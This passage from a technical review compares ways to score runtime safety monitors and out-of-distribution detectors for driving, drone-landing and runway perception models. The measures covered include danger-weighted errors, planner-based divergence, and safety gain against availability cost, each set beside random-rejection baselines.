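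The researchers ranked their nine networks with 1,500 combinations of limits. With a half-metre tolerance for box positions, 567 of the combinations gave a different ranking from ordinary average precision, and with a 4-metre tolerance, 1,425 did. However, many of the networks had nearly equal scores. In one example, the top two swapped places with scores of 0.837 and 0.835 on ordinary average precision and 0.877 and 0.881 on the weighted version.

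### How badly would someone be hurt?

Criticality doesn't include what a collision would do to the people in it. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply a measure of how much an object matters to the car's safety by the expected severity of a collision with it. For most objects, the first factor depends on how soon and how closely the paths will meet. For pedestrians, who can change direction abruptly, it is 1 whenever they are within about 5 or 6 metres at normal walking speed. The severity of hitting a pedestrian comes from a statistical model of past accidents that uses the vehicle's speed V and the pedestrian's age A:

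P(serious injury) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A))

With V in kilometres per hour, the chance of serious injury for a pedestrian hit at 36 km/h, the speed in our example, is 39 percent at age 30 and 73 percent at age 80. The conversion to a severity score counts any chance below 50 percent as no harm to the pedestrian and keeps the score below 0.4. This seems too lenient, because an error that seriously injures two in five of the people hit is dangerous.

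The final object score gives extra weight to the worst cases, so that many good detections can't offset one serious mistake. Gamerdinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car approaching an intersection, whose sensors fail to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the sensors found most of the other objects. The researchers used artificial sensor models in scenes that all end in a collision, so the example shows that the score responds as they intended, but not how well it would predict accidents with a real perception model.

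The full EPSM score also covers lane detection, because lane errors can combine with object-detection errors. A missed vehicle in the next lane is more dangerous if the car also misjudges where its own lane ends.

### Errors in physical units

A weight of 0.3 has no obvious physical meaning. Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of an error. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the required braking is

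a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

Here v is the car's closing speed, R is the distance to the object and t is the reaction time, which the researchers set to 0.3 seconds. For the crossing pedestrian, the required braking is 10² / (2 × (20 − 3)), or 2.9 m/s², which is moderate. If the network still misses the pedestrian a second later, the distance is 10 metres and the required braking is 7.1 m/s², which the researchers class as an emergency. They score each missed object by the highest braking it requires while the network is missing it.

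When a model reports an object that isn't there, the harm is different because the car slows down for no reason. The error's score is the speed the car would lose, which is the average deceleration needed to avoid the object multiplied by how long the model reports it. In one recording, a network reported a non-existent object ahead for 19 seconds. The car would never have had to brake hard, but it would have slowed by 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

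The braking formula gives the waiting pedestrian the same 2.9 m/s², because it uses only distance along the road. Kaul and colleagues first filter out objects that the car couldn't hit within five seconds, but the filter is conservative and doesn't account for lanes and kerbs. It allows for both the car and the object drifting 4 metres sideways in 2 seconds, so it would keep the waiting pedestrian. A separate measure of the steering needed to avoid a collision helps, because the waiting pedestrian is already far enough to the side that the car needs none.

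The researchers applied these measures to three perception systems on the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They followed each error over time and counted it once. The counts below are for cars on nuScenes. A missed car counts as "serious" if the required braking is at least 4 m/s², and an invented car if the speed loss is at least 2.5 m/s.

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
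| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Serious | 696 | 764 | 919 |
| Invented cars | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Serious | 4,816 | 3,468 | 454 |

CenterPoint detected more nonexistent cars than AB3DMOT, but fewer of them would have slowed the vehicle carrying the system much. BEVFusion detected by far the fewest nonexistent cars and missed the most real ones. All three systems used the same confidence threshold, which may suit some better than others, so a different threshold could change the comparison.

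Across both datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors were below the thresholds for a serious error. Many of the errors above the thresholds also posed little danger. About 90 percent of the missed cars rated as serious on nuScenes were off the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The cautious filter kept 98 percent of missed objects, while a stricter one that projects a single path for each vehicle kept only 2 percent. The stricter filter could miss a collision caused by someone changing course. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to find errors that deserve a closer look, and say the measures cannot certify that a system is safe.

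### Measuring the change in the planned path

A more direct approach is to check whether an error would change what the car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network to predict where a car will be over the next 4 seconds from a map and the surrounding objects. This planner divides the area around the car into small squares and estimates the probability that the car will be in each one. The researchers ran it once with the true objects and once with the objects the perception model reported, then measured how much the probabilities differed.

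The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of position x when the planner has the true objects, and Q(x) is its probability when the planner has the reported ones. The sum of the divergences over the time steps is the planning KL divergence, or PKL. It is zero if the perception model makes no errors, and it has no upper limit.

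In the example of the two pedestrians, suppose the planner can only stop or drive on, and gives stopping a probability of 90 percent when both pedestrians are visible. Without the crossing pedestrian, the probability of stopping falls to 10 percent, and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76. Without the waiting pedestrian, the probability falls only to 89 percent, and the divergence is about 0.0005. Unlike the criticality formula, PKL needs no limits for distance and time, because the planner has learned from recorded driving which objects matter.

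In tests on nuScenes, PKL penalised the removal of near and fast-moving vehicles more than that of distant and slow ones, while the dataset's standard score hardly changed. Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of error patterns that the two scores ranked differently and asked which pattern was more dangerous. In 79 percent of 730 responses, people chose the pattern that PKL ranked as worse. The participants were online workers, and their comments suggested that some had misunderstood the task. The result is therefore modest evidence that PKL matches human judgement and little evidence that it predicts actual collisions.

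PKL also depends on the planner. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with average precision for several perception models. The two measures agreed overall but diverged in dense traffic, at intersections, in rain and at night. For one model, PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving at up to 2 metres per second, though average precision was nearly the same (0.49 and 0.51). The planner also isn't given the car's route, so at an intersection it may have no basis for choosing between a left and a right turn.

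An error can matter to the planner without changing its path. In an example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), falsely detected objects near the car greatly changed the costs the planner assigned to its options, but the planner's behaviour and PKL barely changed. Whether this is a flaw in PKL depends on what PKL is used for. The error did little harm then, but it may have brought the planner closer to a bad decision.

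### Do the danger measures agree?

In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with the criticality measure by adding errors to a perception model's output. They drew 1,000 random moments from nuScenes and created three versions of the model's output. One was unchanged, one had up to three invented cars placed near the vehicle, and one had up to three correctly detected nearby cars removed. After exclusions, each version contained 739 to 923 moments. They combined weighted precision and weighted recall into an F1 score to get one criticality score for each moment.

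The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures. A value of 1 would mean that the measures rank the moments identically by safety, and 0 would mean that their rankings are unrelated.

| Model output | All moments | Moments with at most four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Cars removed | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Cars invented | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Scores on both measures got worse when the researchers added errors, but PKL was more sensitive to detections of cars that weren't there, and criticality was more sensitive to missed cars. The two measures agreed most when cars were missing from simple scenes.

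At one intersection, PKL and the criticality score ranked two perception models differently. PKL, where lower is better, favoured PointPillars over SSN, 0.68 to 3.67. The criticality score, where higher is better, favoured SSN, 0.96 to 0.69, mainly because PointPillars had detected two nonexistent cars just in front of the vehicle. When the researchers removed the closest correctly detected car from SSN's output, the criticality score got worse, as expected, but PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31. The planned path had moved nearer to the correct one even though the model now missed a car turning left just in front of the vehicle.

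Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using the measures together. Criticality can distinguish missed objects from invented ones, whereas PKL combines both kinds of error in one number. The experiment has no record of which errors led to collisions, so it can't show which measure is closer to the real danger. Because the correlations are so low, a monitor tuned to reduce one measure might do little to reduce the other.

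### Adding danger to the risk-coverage curve

All these measures can score a monitor as well as a perception model. Generalized risk, the share of all inputs that end in an accepted error, counts each error as 1. Replacing the 1 with a danger weight gives

danger-weighted risk = (sum of the danger weights of accepted errors) / (all inputs)

Suppose the model processes ten images. In one it misses the crossing pedestrian, in another it misses the waiting pedestrian, and it gets the other eight right. Two monitors each accept eight images, including one of the two with errors. The weights are those with the narrow limits.

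| Error the monitor accepts | Generalized risk | Danger-weighted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting pedestrian missed | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Crossing pedestrian missed | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The monitors get equal scores on the usual measure, although one lets through a likely collision. With the wide limits, their danger-weighted risks would also be almost equal. An experimenter should therefore fix the limits before testing and check whether other reasonable limits change the result.

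Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives a danger-weighted risk-coverage curve. The area under it is a version of AUGRC with a graded loss, which Traub and colleagues' definition allows. If an image contains several errors, the experimenter must either add their weights or use only the largest. Adding them makes crowded scenes count for more, but using only the largest ignores a second person in danger. PKL avoids this choice because it gives one figure for the whole scene. With Kaul and colleagues' measure, the risk of missed objects would be in units of required braking.

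The studies that developed these danger weights used them to score perception models, and none used them to score an OOD detector's alarms. KGFP's evaluation partly accounts for danger because it counts only missed people, but it treats the crossing and the waiting pedestrian alike. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* observes that most OOD research examines how unfamiliar data affect the model, not how the effects spread to the rest of the vehicle.

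Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, distinguish a perception model's errors from the hazards they can lead to. Their monitor learns readable rules about when the model can be trusted, based on conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. They consider a set of conditions suitable for driving if errors there lead to an acceptably small proportion of hazards. They compared their monitor with existing runtime monitors by how much each reduced hazardous situations and how far the car could still carry out its task. In their driving data, their monitor improved safety more than the others while keeping the system available.

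Weighting failures by danger requires more information than labeling them does. To compute criticality, an experimenter needs the true position and speed of every object, which driving datasets such as nuScenes provide but collections of single photographs such as COCO don't. Researchers could therefore use driving datasets to calculate danger-weighted risk for existing OOD detectors without collecting new data.

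## Does acting on the alarms make the whole system safer?

Catching a model's error makes a system safer only if the system's response to the alarm is less dangerous than the error would have been. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures that take this response into account and tried them on an image classifier, a simulated car and a drone. For the car and the drone, the monitors looked much less useful when judged by what happened to the whole system than by how many errors they caught.

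### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The measures start from two scores for each moment of operation. The safety reward, rˢ, is high when the situation is safe and very low when, for example, the car hits a pedestrian. The mission reward, rᴹ, reflects progress with the task, such as whether the car is moving. One prediction can affect everything that happens afterwards, so the researchers add up the rewards from the next time step to the end of the episode, T:

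safety return: Rˢ(xₜ) = rˢ(zₜ₊₁) + … + rˢ(z_T)

mission return: Rᴹ(xₜ) = rᴹ(zₜ₊₁) + … + rᴹ(z_T)

Here xₜ is the input at time t, and each z is a later state of the system and its surroundings. The returns depend on which system is operating. Let f be the model alone, (f, m) the model with its monitor, and f* a perfect model. Then

safety gain = average of Rˢ(f, m) − Rˢ(f)

residual hazard = average of Rˢ(f*) − Rˢ(f, m)

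availability cost = average of Rᴹ(f) − Rᴹ(f, m)

The averages cover the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and give more weight to more likely situations. Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation the system gives up. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the average of Rˢ(f*) − Rˢ(f), the danger that the model's errors cause without a monitor. This sum doesn't depend on the monitor, so it must be the same for any two monitors tested on the same model and data. Safety gain is negative if acting on the alarms is more dangerous than ignoring them.

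Nobody can compute these averages exactly. A single camera image doesn't determine what will happen next, so an experimenter has to estimate the returns with a simulator or a simple rule. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet, or the right output for each, so the experimenter averages over a labeled test set and assumes it represents real use. Using these measures also means assuming that the system would act safely if its perception were perfect.

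### Returns of 0 and 1

The simplest rule for a classifier sets the safety return to 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong answer, and to 1 otherwise. It sets the mission return to 0 if the monitor rejects a right answer, and to 1 otherwise. Without a monitor, the system accepts every answer, which gives four cases:

| Answer | Monitor | Safety return without → with monitor | Mission return without → with monitor |
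|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | rejects | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| wrong | accepts | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| right | rejects | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| right | accepts | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Safety improves only in the first row, and availability falls only in the third. A perfect model always has a safety return of 1, so some hazard remains only in the second row. For n inputs, the measures are therefore simple counts:

safety gain = caught errors / n

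residual hazard = missed errors / n

availability cost = false alarms / n

A later test on runway images, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, uses the measures in this form.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor flags 60 of the errors and 90 of the correct answers. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.09. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the monitor's recall, 60 percent, and dividing the availability cost by the accuracy gives its false-alarm rate, 10 percent. The residual hazard equals the generalized risk at the monitor's threshold.

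In this form, the measures provide no information beyond older scores. Their advantage is that an experimenter can choose other returns. In selective classification, a graded loss can make one accepted error count for more than another, but it can't represent a rejection that puts the system in danger.

### Two ways to score the same monitors

The first trial used a small classifier that got 79 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images right. Guérin and colleagues changed the brightness of the 10,000 test images to create shifted inputs. They built two monitors from isolation forests, which flag a point if a few random splits separate it from the rest of the data. One monitor used the classifier's features, and the other used features from an autoencoder trained on the same photographs. They set both thresholds to reject 30 percent of the training images.

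They scored the monitors with returns of 0 and 1, first using failure labels:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

The autoencoder monitor caught more errors but reduced availability by twice as much. The researchers attribute this to the monitor having no information about the classifier's predictions.

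They then used membership labels, counting every alarm on a brightness-changed image as a gain and every alarm on an original as a loss. The autoencoder monitor again had a much higher safety gain than the other monitor, this time because its features revealed changed brightness better. Rejecting a changed image that the classifier had got right was a false alarm under the first rule and a success under the second.

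### What would a random monitor gain?

A monitor can raise its safety gain simply by rejecting more inputs. To see how much of the gain comes from recognising errors, we can compare it with a monitor that rejects the same share of inputs at random. If it rejects a share q and the model gets a share e wrong, it will on average reject the same share q of the errors:

safety gain by chance = q × e

If a monitor rejects a share q of inputs at random and the model is wrong on a share e of all inputs, the residual hazard is (1 − q) × e and the availability cost is q × (1 − e). When returns are either 0 or 1, q and e can be calculated from the published measures. Every rejected input is either a caught error or a false alarm, so q is the safety gain plus the availability cost. Every error is either caught or missed, so e is the safety gain plus the residual hazard.

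In the classification trial, the monitor with classifier features rejected 0.074 + 0.154, or 22.8 percent, of the images. The classifier got 0.074 + 0.251, or 32.5 percent, of them wrong. Rejecting the same share of images at random would give an expected gain of 0.228 × 0.325, or 0.074, which is what the monitor achieved. It flagged the same share of right and wrong answers, 22.8 percent. The autoencoder monitor rejected 48.8 percent of the images, for which the expected gain from random rejection is 0.158. Its actual gain was 0.184, so only 0.026 came from distinguishing errors from correct answers.

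This comparison is calculated from the published table, which doesn't include a random monitor. Guérin and colleagues built these monitors to demonstrate the measures, so the result is weak evidence about the best available ones. However, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) also tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random one.

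Salvi and colleagues included a random monitor when they tested monitors for a network that locates objects in street scenes. The random monitor had a safety gain of 0.202 and an availability cost of 0.236. Two of the trained monitors, a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree, had safety gains of 0.185 and 0.193 and availability costs of about 0.21, and the researchers judged them no better than random at improving safety. The researchers' own rule-based monitor had the smallest safety gain of the five, 0.0175, but its advantage was a low availability cost of 0.014. Safety gain and hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences in this comparison mean little.

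Salvi and colleagues also separately counted the misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead, which occurred in about a dozen images. Their own monitor caught none of these misses. A neural network trained as a monitor caught about 85 percent, but it rejected 77 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 77 percent of the misses on average.

### Braking for a pedestrian

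Guérin and colleagues ran their second trial in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives down a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if a YOLOv5 network finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor raises an alarm if detections change implausibly from one frame to the next, or if the image has too little contrast, which may mean fog or a faulty camera. Any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, most at several strengths.

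They first scored each frame by whether the network had made an error and the monitor had caught it. They then scored what happened to the car, using two rewards. The safety reward was −1 in frames with a collision and 0 otherwise, and the mission reward was 1 while the car was moving and 0 once it had stopped.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
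| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

This is a good monitor by the first method, because it caught three quarters of the errors and its gain was three times the chance level of 0.062. It prevented half of the accidents by the second method, but it cut the car's availability by 80 percent.

The availability cost rose so much because a false alarm affects only one frame in the first method but stops the car for the rest of the run in the second. Each run lasts 220 frames, so a false alarm at frame 44 can lose the remaining 176 frames, or 80 percent of the run.

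The safety figures depend on very few accidents. Fifteen percent of 53 runs is about eight accidents, and the monitor prevented about four of them. If it had prevented one more or one fewer, the share prevented would have been 63 or 38 percent instead of 50. The runs also repeat a single scene with different image faults, so we can't tell from them how the monitor would do in other scenes.

As a chance baseline, suppose the car had no monitor but stayed parked in a randomly chosen half of the runs. On average, it would avoid half of the accidents, as the monitored car did, but lose only half of its driving. The monitor recognised errors much better than chance, but acting on its alarms made the car no safer than this baseline and less available. Eight accidents are too few to show that random stopping would be as safe.

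Comparing an action taken in response to an alarm with the same action taken at other times can show whether the alarm matters. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, tested an alarm based on how hard a simulated vehicle's controller has to work to avoid a collision. In 85 collisions, this alarm came in time for the vehicle to brake, while none of 15 alarms based on distance and motion did. When the researchers replayed these 85 scenes with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the vehicle avoided 82 of the collisions. But they acknowledge that they haven't yet run the control, applying the same braking when there was no alarm. Without it, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing and how much from simply braking in a scene that would otherwise end in a crash.

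### Landing a drone

A drone that loses its navigation over a city may come down on a busy road and kill someone, according to the safety analysis in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021). *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) describes a system the same researchers then built to look for a safer place to land.

The drone takes a photograph from about 50 metres up, and a segmentation network marks the roads, buildings, trees and low vegetation in it. The network runs on a lower-resolution copy because processing the full image would take about a minute. The system picks out possible landing sites and ranks them by how hazardous they look. The monitor then checks the best site by running the network again on that patch at full resolution. If it finds anything forbidden, such as a road, it rejects the site and moves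 on to the next. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

Guérin and colleagues used this system for their third trial, with 70 photographs and five altered versions of each. They left out availability cost because the only purpose of an emergency landing is to protect people. One method scored each site separately, with a safety return of 0 for an unsafe site that the monitor accepted and 1 otherwise. The other compared the places where the drone would land with and without the monitor. A place scored 0 if it contained anything forbidden, and otherwise

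safety score = κ + (1 − κ) × (1 − average hazard)

The average hazard is between 0 and 1 and depends on what covers the ground. The constant κ keeps the score of every permitted site well above the scores of forbidden ones, and the original landing study set it to 0.5. Low vegetation has a hazard of 0, so a grassy site scores 1.

Three examples show how the two methods differ:

| Best-ranked site | After the monitor rejects it | Change in safety score |
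|---|---|---|
| Road | Drone lands on grass | +1 |
| Road | No site accepted, parachute opens over a road | 0 |
| Grass | No site accepted, parachute opens over a road | −1 |

The first method counts both rejections of a road as successes and doesn't penalise the rejection of the grass. Switching to the second method lowered the safety gain from 0.805 to 0.108 and raised the residual hazard from 0.195 to 0.212.

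Part of this fall comes from a change of scale. With the first method, gain and hazard add up to 1, so the gain appears to be the share of unsafe sites that the monitor rejected. The monitor's recall in the landing study, averaged over the six versions of the images, is also 0.805. With the second method, the total danger is 0.320, and the monitor removed 0.108 of this, or 34 percent. The fairer comparison is therefore 81 percent with 34 percent, which is still a large drop.

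In the landing study by Guérin and colleagues, false alarms reduced the benefit. The table gives the full-resolution monitor's results for each version of the images.

| Images | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Brightness changed | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.099 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
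| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Pixel trap | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.087 |

With motion blur, the monitor rejected the most unsafe sites but had by far the smallest safety gain, because it also rejected half of the safe ones. A stricter monitor rejected a site if the network was unsure whether part of it was dangerous. On images with shifted pixels, it rejected 80.8 percent of unsafe sites, up from 69.5 percent, but the safety gain fell from 0.134 to 0.053. On images with changed brightness, the gain rose from 0.144 to 0.164.

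Even so, the monitors improved safety on average in every condition. Letting the network choose a landing site helped more than adding the monitor. On the original images, it improved the score by 0.502 compared with opening the parachute at once, and the monitor added 0.144. These scores come from labeled photographs, not flights. The photographs were taken at a downward angle and don't show the spot beneath the drone, so the researchers used the bottom centre of the image instead.

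### Why the fallback action matters

In the simulated car, a false alarm only reduces availability, because the researchers treat stopping as harmless. A false alarm can be dangerous for the drone, whose fallback may be worse than the site the monitor rejected.

A false alarm can be dangerous in Borg and colleagues' braking system too, because the fallback there is not to brake. Their out-of-distribution detector rejected 2,762 correct detections. With returns of 0 and 1, these would count as lost availability, though in each of those images the system ignored a real pedestrian and left the driver to brake. The detector also rejected 307 false detections. Going by these counts alone, it makes the system safer only if failing to brake for a pedestrian does less than a ninth as much harm as braking for nothing. This ratio is rough, because some of the 307 were real children with inaccurate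 outlines and because a car takes several images of each pedestrian.

No fallback is safe everywhere. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues note that returning control to a human driver can be hazardous when someone must react fast, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. They also describe a more successful case, in which monitoring a neural network that controlled a simulated taxiing aircraft prevented every runway excursion in the test data. This may be partly because a slow aircraft on the ground can usually stop without much danger.

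Sometimes the fallback is too weak to help even after a correct alarm. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of the simulated drives that still failed did so after the fallback had started. Dense traffic often left it too little room to recover, so a better detector would not have prevented those failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that one fault can disable both safeguards. For example, a car with a dirty camera lens may need the same camera to pull over.

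Engineers can avoid some of these failures by designing the monitor and fallback together. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that slightly changes the normal route so that the vehicle can always reach a safe state if the monitor rejects the perception model's output, instead of assuming that a safe fallback always exists. This reduces efficiency somewhat even when there is no alarm.

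### How many false alarms can a system afford?

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) compared responses to the same situation by replaying it. They used simulated robot arms whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulation at regular intervals and restarted it many times from each saved point. In some restarts the robot carried on as before, and in others it first made a scripted recovery movement.

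The researchers called a point recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of completing the task from there. Of 66 failed attempts by one controller, 14 had a recoverable point if the robot could only carry on, and 34 did if it could also use the recovery movement. In some other tests, the recovery movement made success less likely. Whether an alarm at a given moment was useful could therefore depend on what the robot did next.

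A third possible response is to stop and start again, which saves time on a failing attempt but wastes it on one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, s the cost saved by stopping a failure early, and c the extra cost of a false alarm. The monitor breaks even when its false-alarm rate, f, satisfies

p × d × s = (1 − p) × f × c

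f = (p × d × s) / ((1 − p) × c)

For example, 66 of 481 attempts failed in one of the tests. If the monitor catches every failure and a false alarm costs five times what an early stop saves, the break-even false-alarm rate f is 66/415 × 1/5, or 3.2 percent. With the costs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, made the cost per completed task higher than never stopping. The monitors came out ahead on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none had a lower cost than never intervening.

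These results mainly measure lost time, and every failed attempt in the tests ran out of time. If a failure could injure someone, stopping early would be much more valuable, and many more false alarms would be acceptable.

### Who chooses the returns?

One objection is that whoever defines the returns largely decides the result. In the landing study, a site full of people scores better than one full of trees (0.83 against 0.5, with κ at 0.5), because the drone comes down by parachute and the trees may hide something dangerous. A city that had to approve the drone might reverse that order, which could change which monitor looks best. The three measures also don't determine how much availability is worth giving up for a given safety gain. A monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard when returns are 0 or 1, but it leaves no model output to use.

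Guérin and colleagues reply that every evaluation rests on such assumptions and that most don't state them. Counting errors assumes that all errors are equally dangerous and that rejecting a correct answer is never dangerous. For a road-sign classifier, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit would count the same as mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit. Scoring with membership labels assumes that the model is reliable on all familiar inputs and should never be used on shifted ones.

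This reply is a good reason to state the returns, but it doesn't show that any particular choice is right. Ferreira and colleagues' survey calls the effect of perception errors on whole-system safety an unsolved problem. An experimenter can still check whether a disputed assumption changes the conclusion.

In the braking trial, for example, the researchers assumed that stopping in the road is harmless. A monitor that cuts availability by 80 percent must stop the car early in at least 80 percent of the runs, which is 43 of 53. About four of those stops prevented an accident, and at least 39 did not. If each of those 39 did a tenth as much harm on average as hitting a pedestrian, together they would cancel the safety gain. The average harm is probably far lower on a quiet city street, so the gain would remain there, but it might disappear on a motorway, where a sudden stop can cause a serious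 crash.

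## When is it better to detect unfamiliar input than to predict errors?

OOD detection is most useful when a perception model is unreliable throughout a condition, such as heavy sensor noise. Noise also disturbs the model's internal features, so a monitor that uses those features to predict errors may fail when the model does. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared both kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

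### Three monitors for a runway detector

The network is a small version of YOLOv5, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match it (IoU below 0.7).

The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the system's operational design domain. The designers defined this domain as clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees. The monitor checks only position and attitude because the dataset doesn't record the weather.

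The image-statistics monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags the image if any of these values lies beyond a cut-off set from the training images, such as the start of their most extreme 1 percent.

The internal-feature monitor is an out-of-model-scope monitor, meant to flag the network's errors. It works like Outside-the-Box and is fitted only to the network's correct detections in the training images.

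Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for monitors that don't use the network's features or outputs. An unusual feature may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and a monitor that relies on features can't distinguish the two cases. By this definition, softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance are error predictors, although researchers usually test them as OOD detectors.

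### Ordinary images

The ordinary test set has 2,212 images of 79 other runways, and the network got 20.2 percent of them wrong. Together, the three monitors caught about half of these errors. They also rejected images that the network got right, and these made up 31 percent of the test set.

The table compares each monitor's safety gain with the gain from rejecting the same share of images at random. The figures for random rejection follow from the published results.

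| Monitor | Images rejected | Safety gain | Gain from random rejection | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.159 |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.150 |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.311 |

The image-statistics monitor caught about 91 errors, while random rejection would have caught about 85. The internal-feature monitor caught about 88, while random rejection would have caught 47. The error predictor is clearly better on ordinary images.

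Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, but random monitors would show this too. Three random monitors that independently rejected the same shares of images would have a combined gain of 0.086, while their separate gains would sum to 0.101. Adding the image-statistics monitor to the other two rejects a further 13 percent of the images. The network is wrong on 18 percent of these, which is also its error rate on all the images that the other two monitors accept, so rejecting the extra images at random would have worked equally well.

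### Corrupted images

The researchers then applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the operating-conditions monitor had nothing to detect. The next table shows the share of the network's errors and correct answers that the other two monitors rejected. A monitor that rejects both at the same rate does no better than chance at picking out errors.

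| Images | Network wrong | Image statistics: errors rejected | Image statistics: correct answers rejected | Internal features: errors rejected | Internal features: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
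| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under heavy noise or defocus blur, the image-statistics monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting nearly every image. This is sensible under heavy noise, because the network was wrong on more than 80% of those images.

Under heavy noise, the internal-feature monitor did worse than random rejection, with a safety gain of 0.047 against 0.108. It accepted 87 percent of the images, and the network was wrong on 89 percent of those. The researchers attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines the features of detected boxes. If noise hides the runway completely, the network may draw no box, leaving the monitor nothing to examine.

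The image-statistics monitor detected fog but didn't pick out the errors within it. It rejected 19 percent of ordinary images, 40 percent in light fog, 79 percent in medium fog and 95 percent in heavy fog. Within medium fog, however, its safety gain was 0.199, while random rejection would have achieved 0.205. The internal-feature monitor did better than chance in the same fog (0.057 against 0.037), though it still missed almost four errors in five.

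The image-statistics monitor also misses some bad conditions. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected about as many images as it did without blur. It responds to a corruption only when the corruption pushes one of its four measurements past a cut-off.

*VLA-Scope* (2026) found a similar pattern in robots that act on camera images and written instructions. A detector correctly identified the kind of change in a robot's surroundings in 91 percent of cases. The robots failed in 27.5 percent of attempts when the layout had changed and in 77.5 percent when the camera had changed, but the kind of change did not determine whether a particular attempt would fail.

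### When should a system reject a whole condition?

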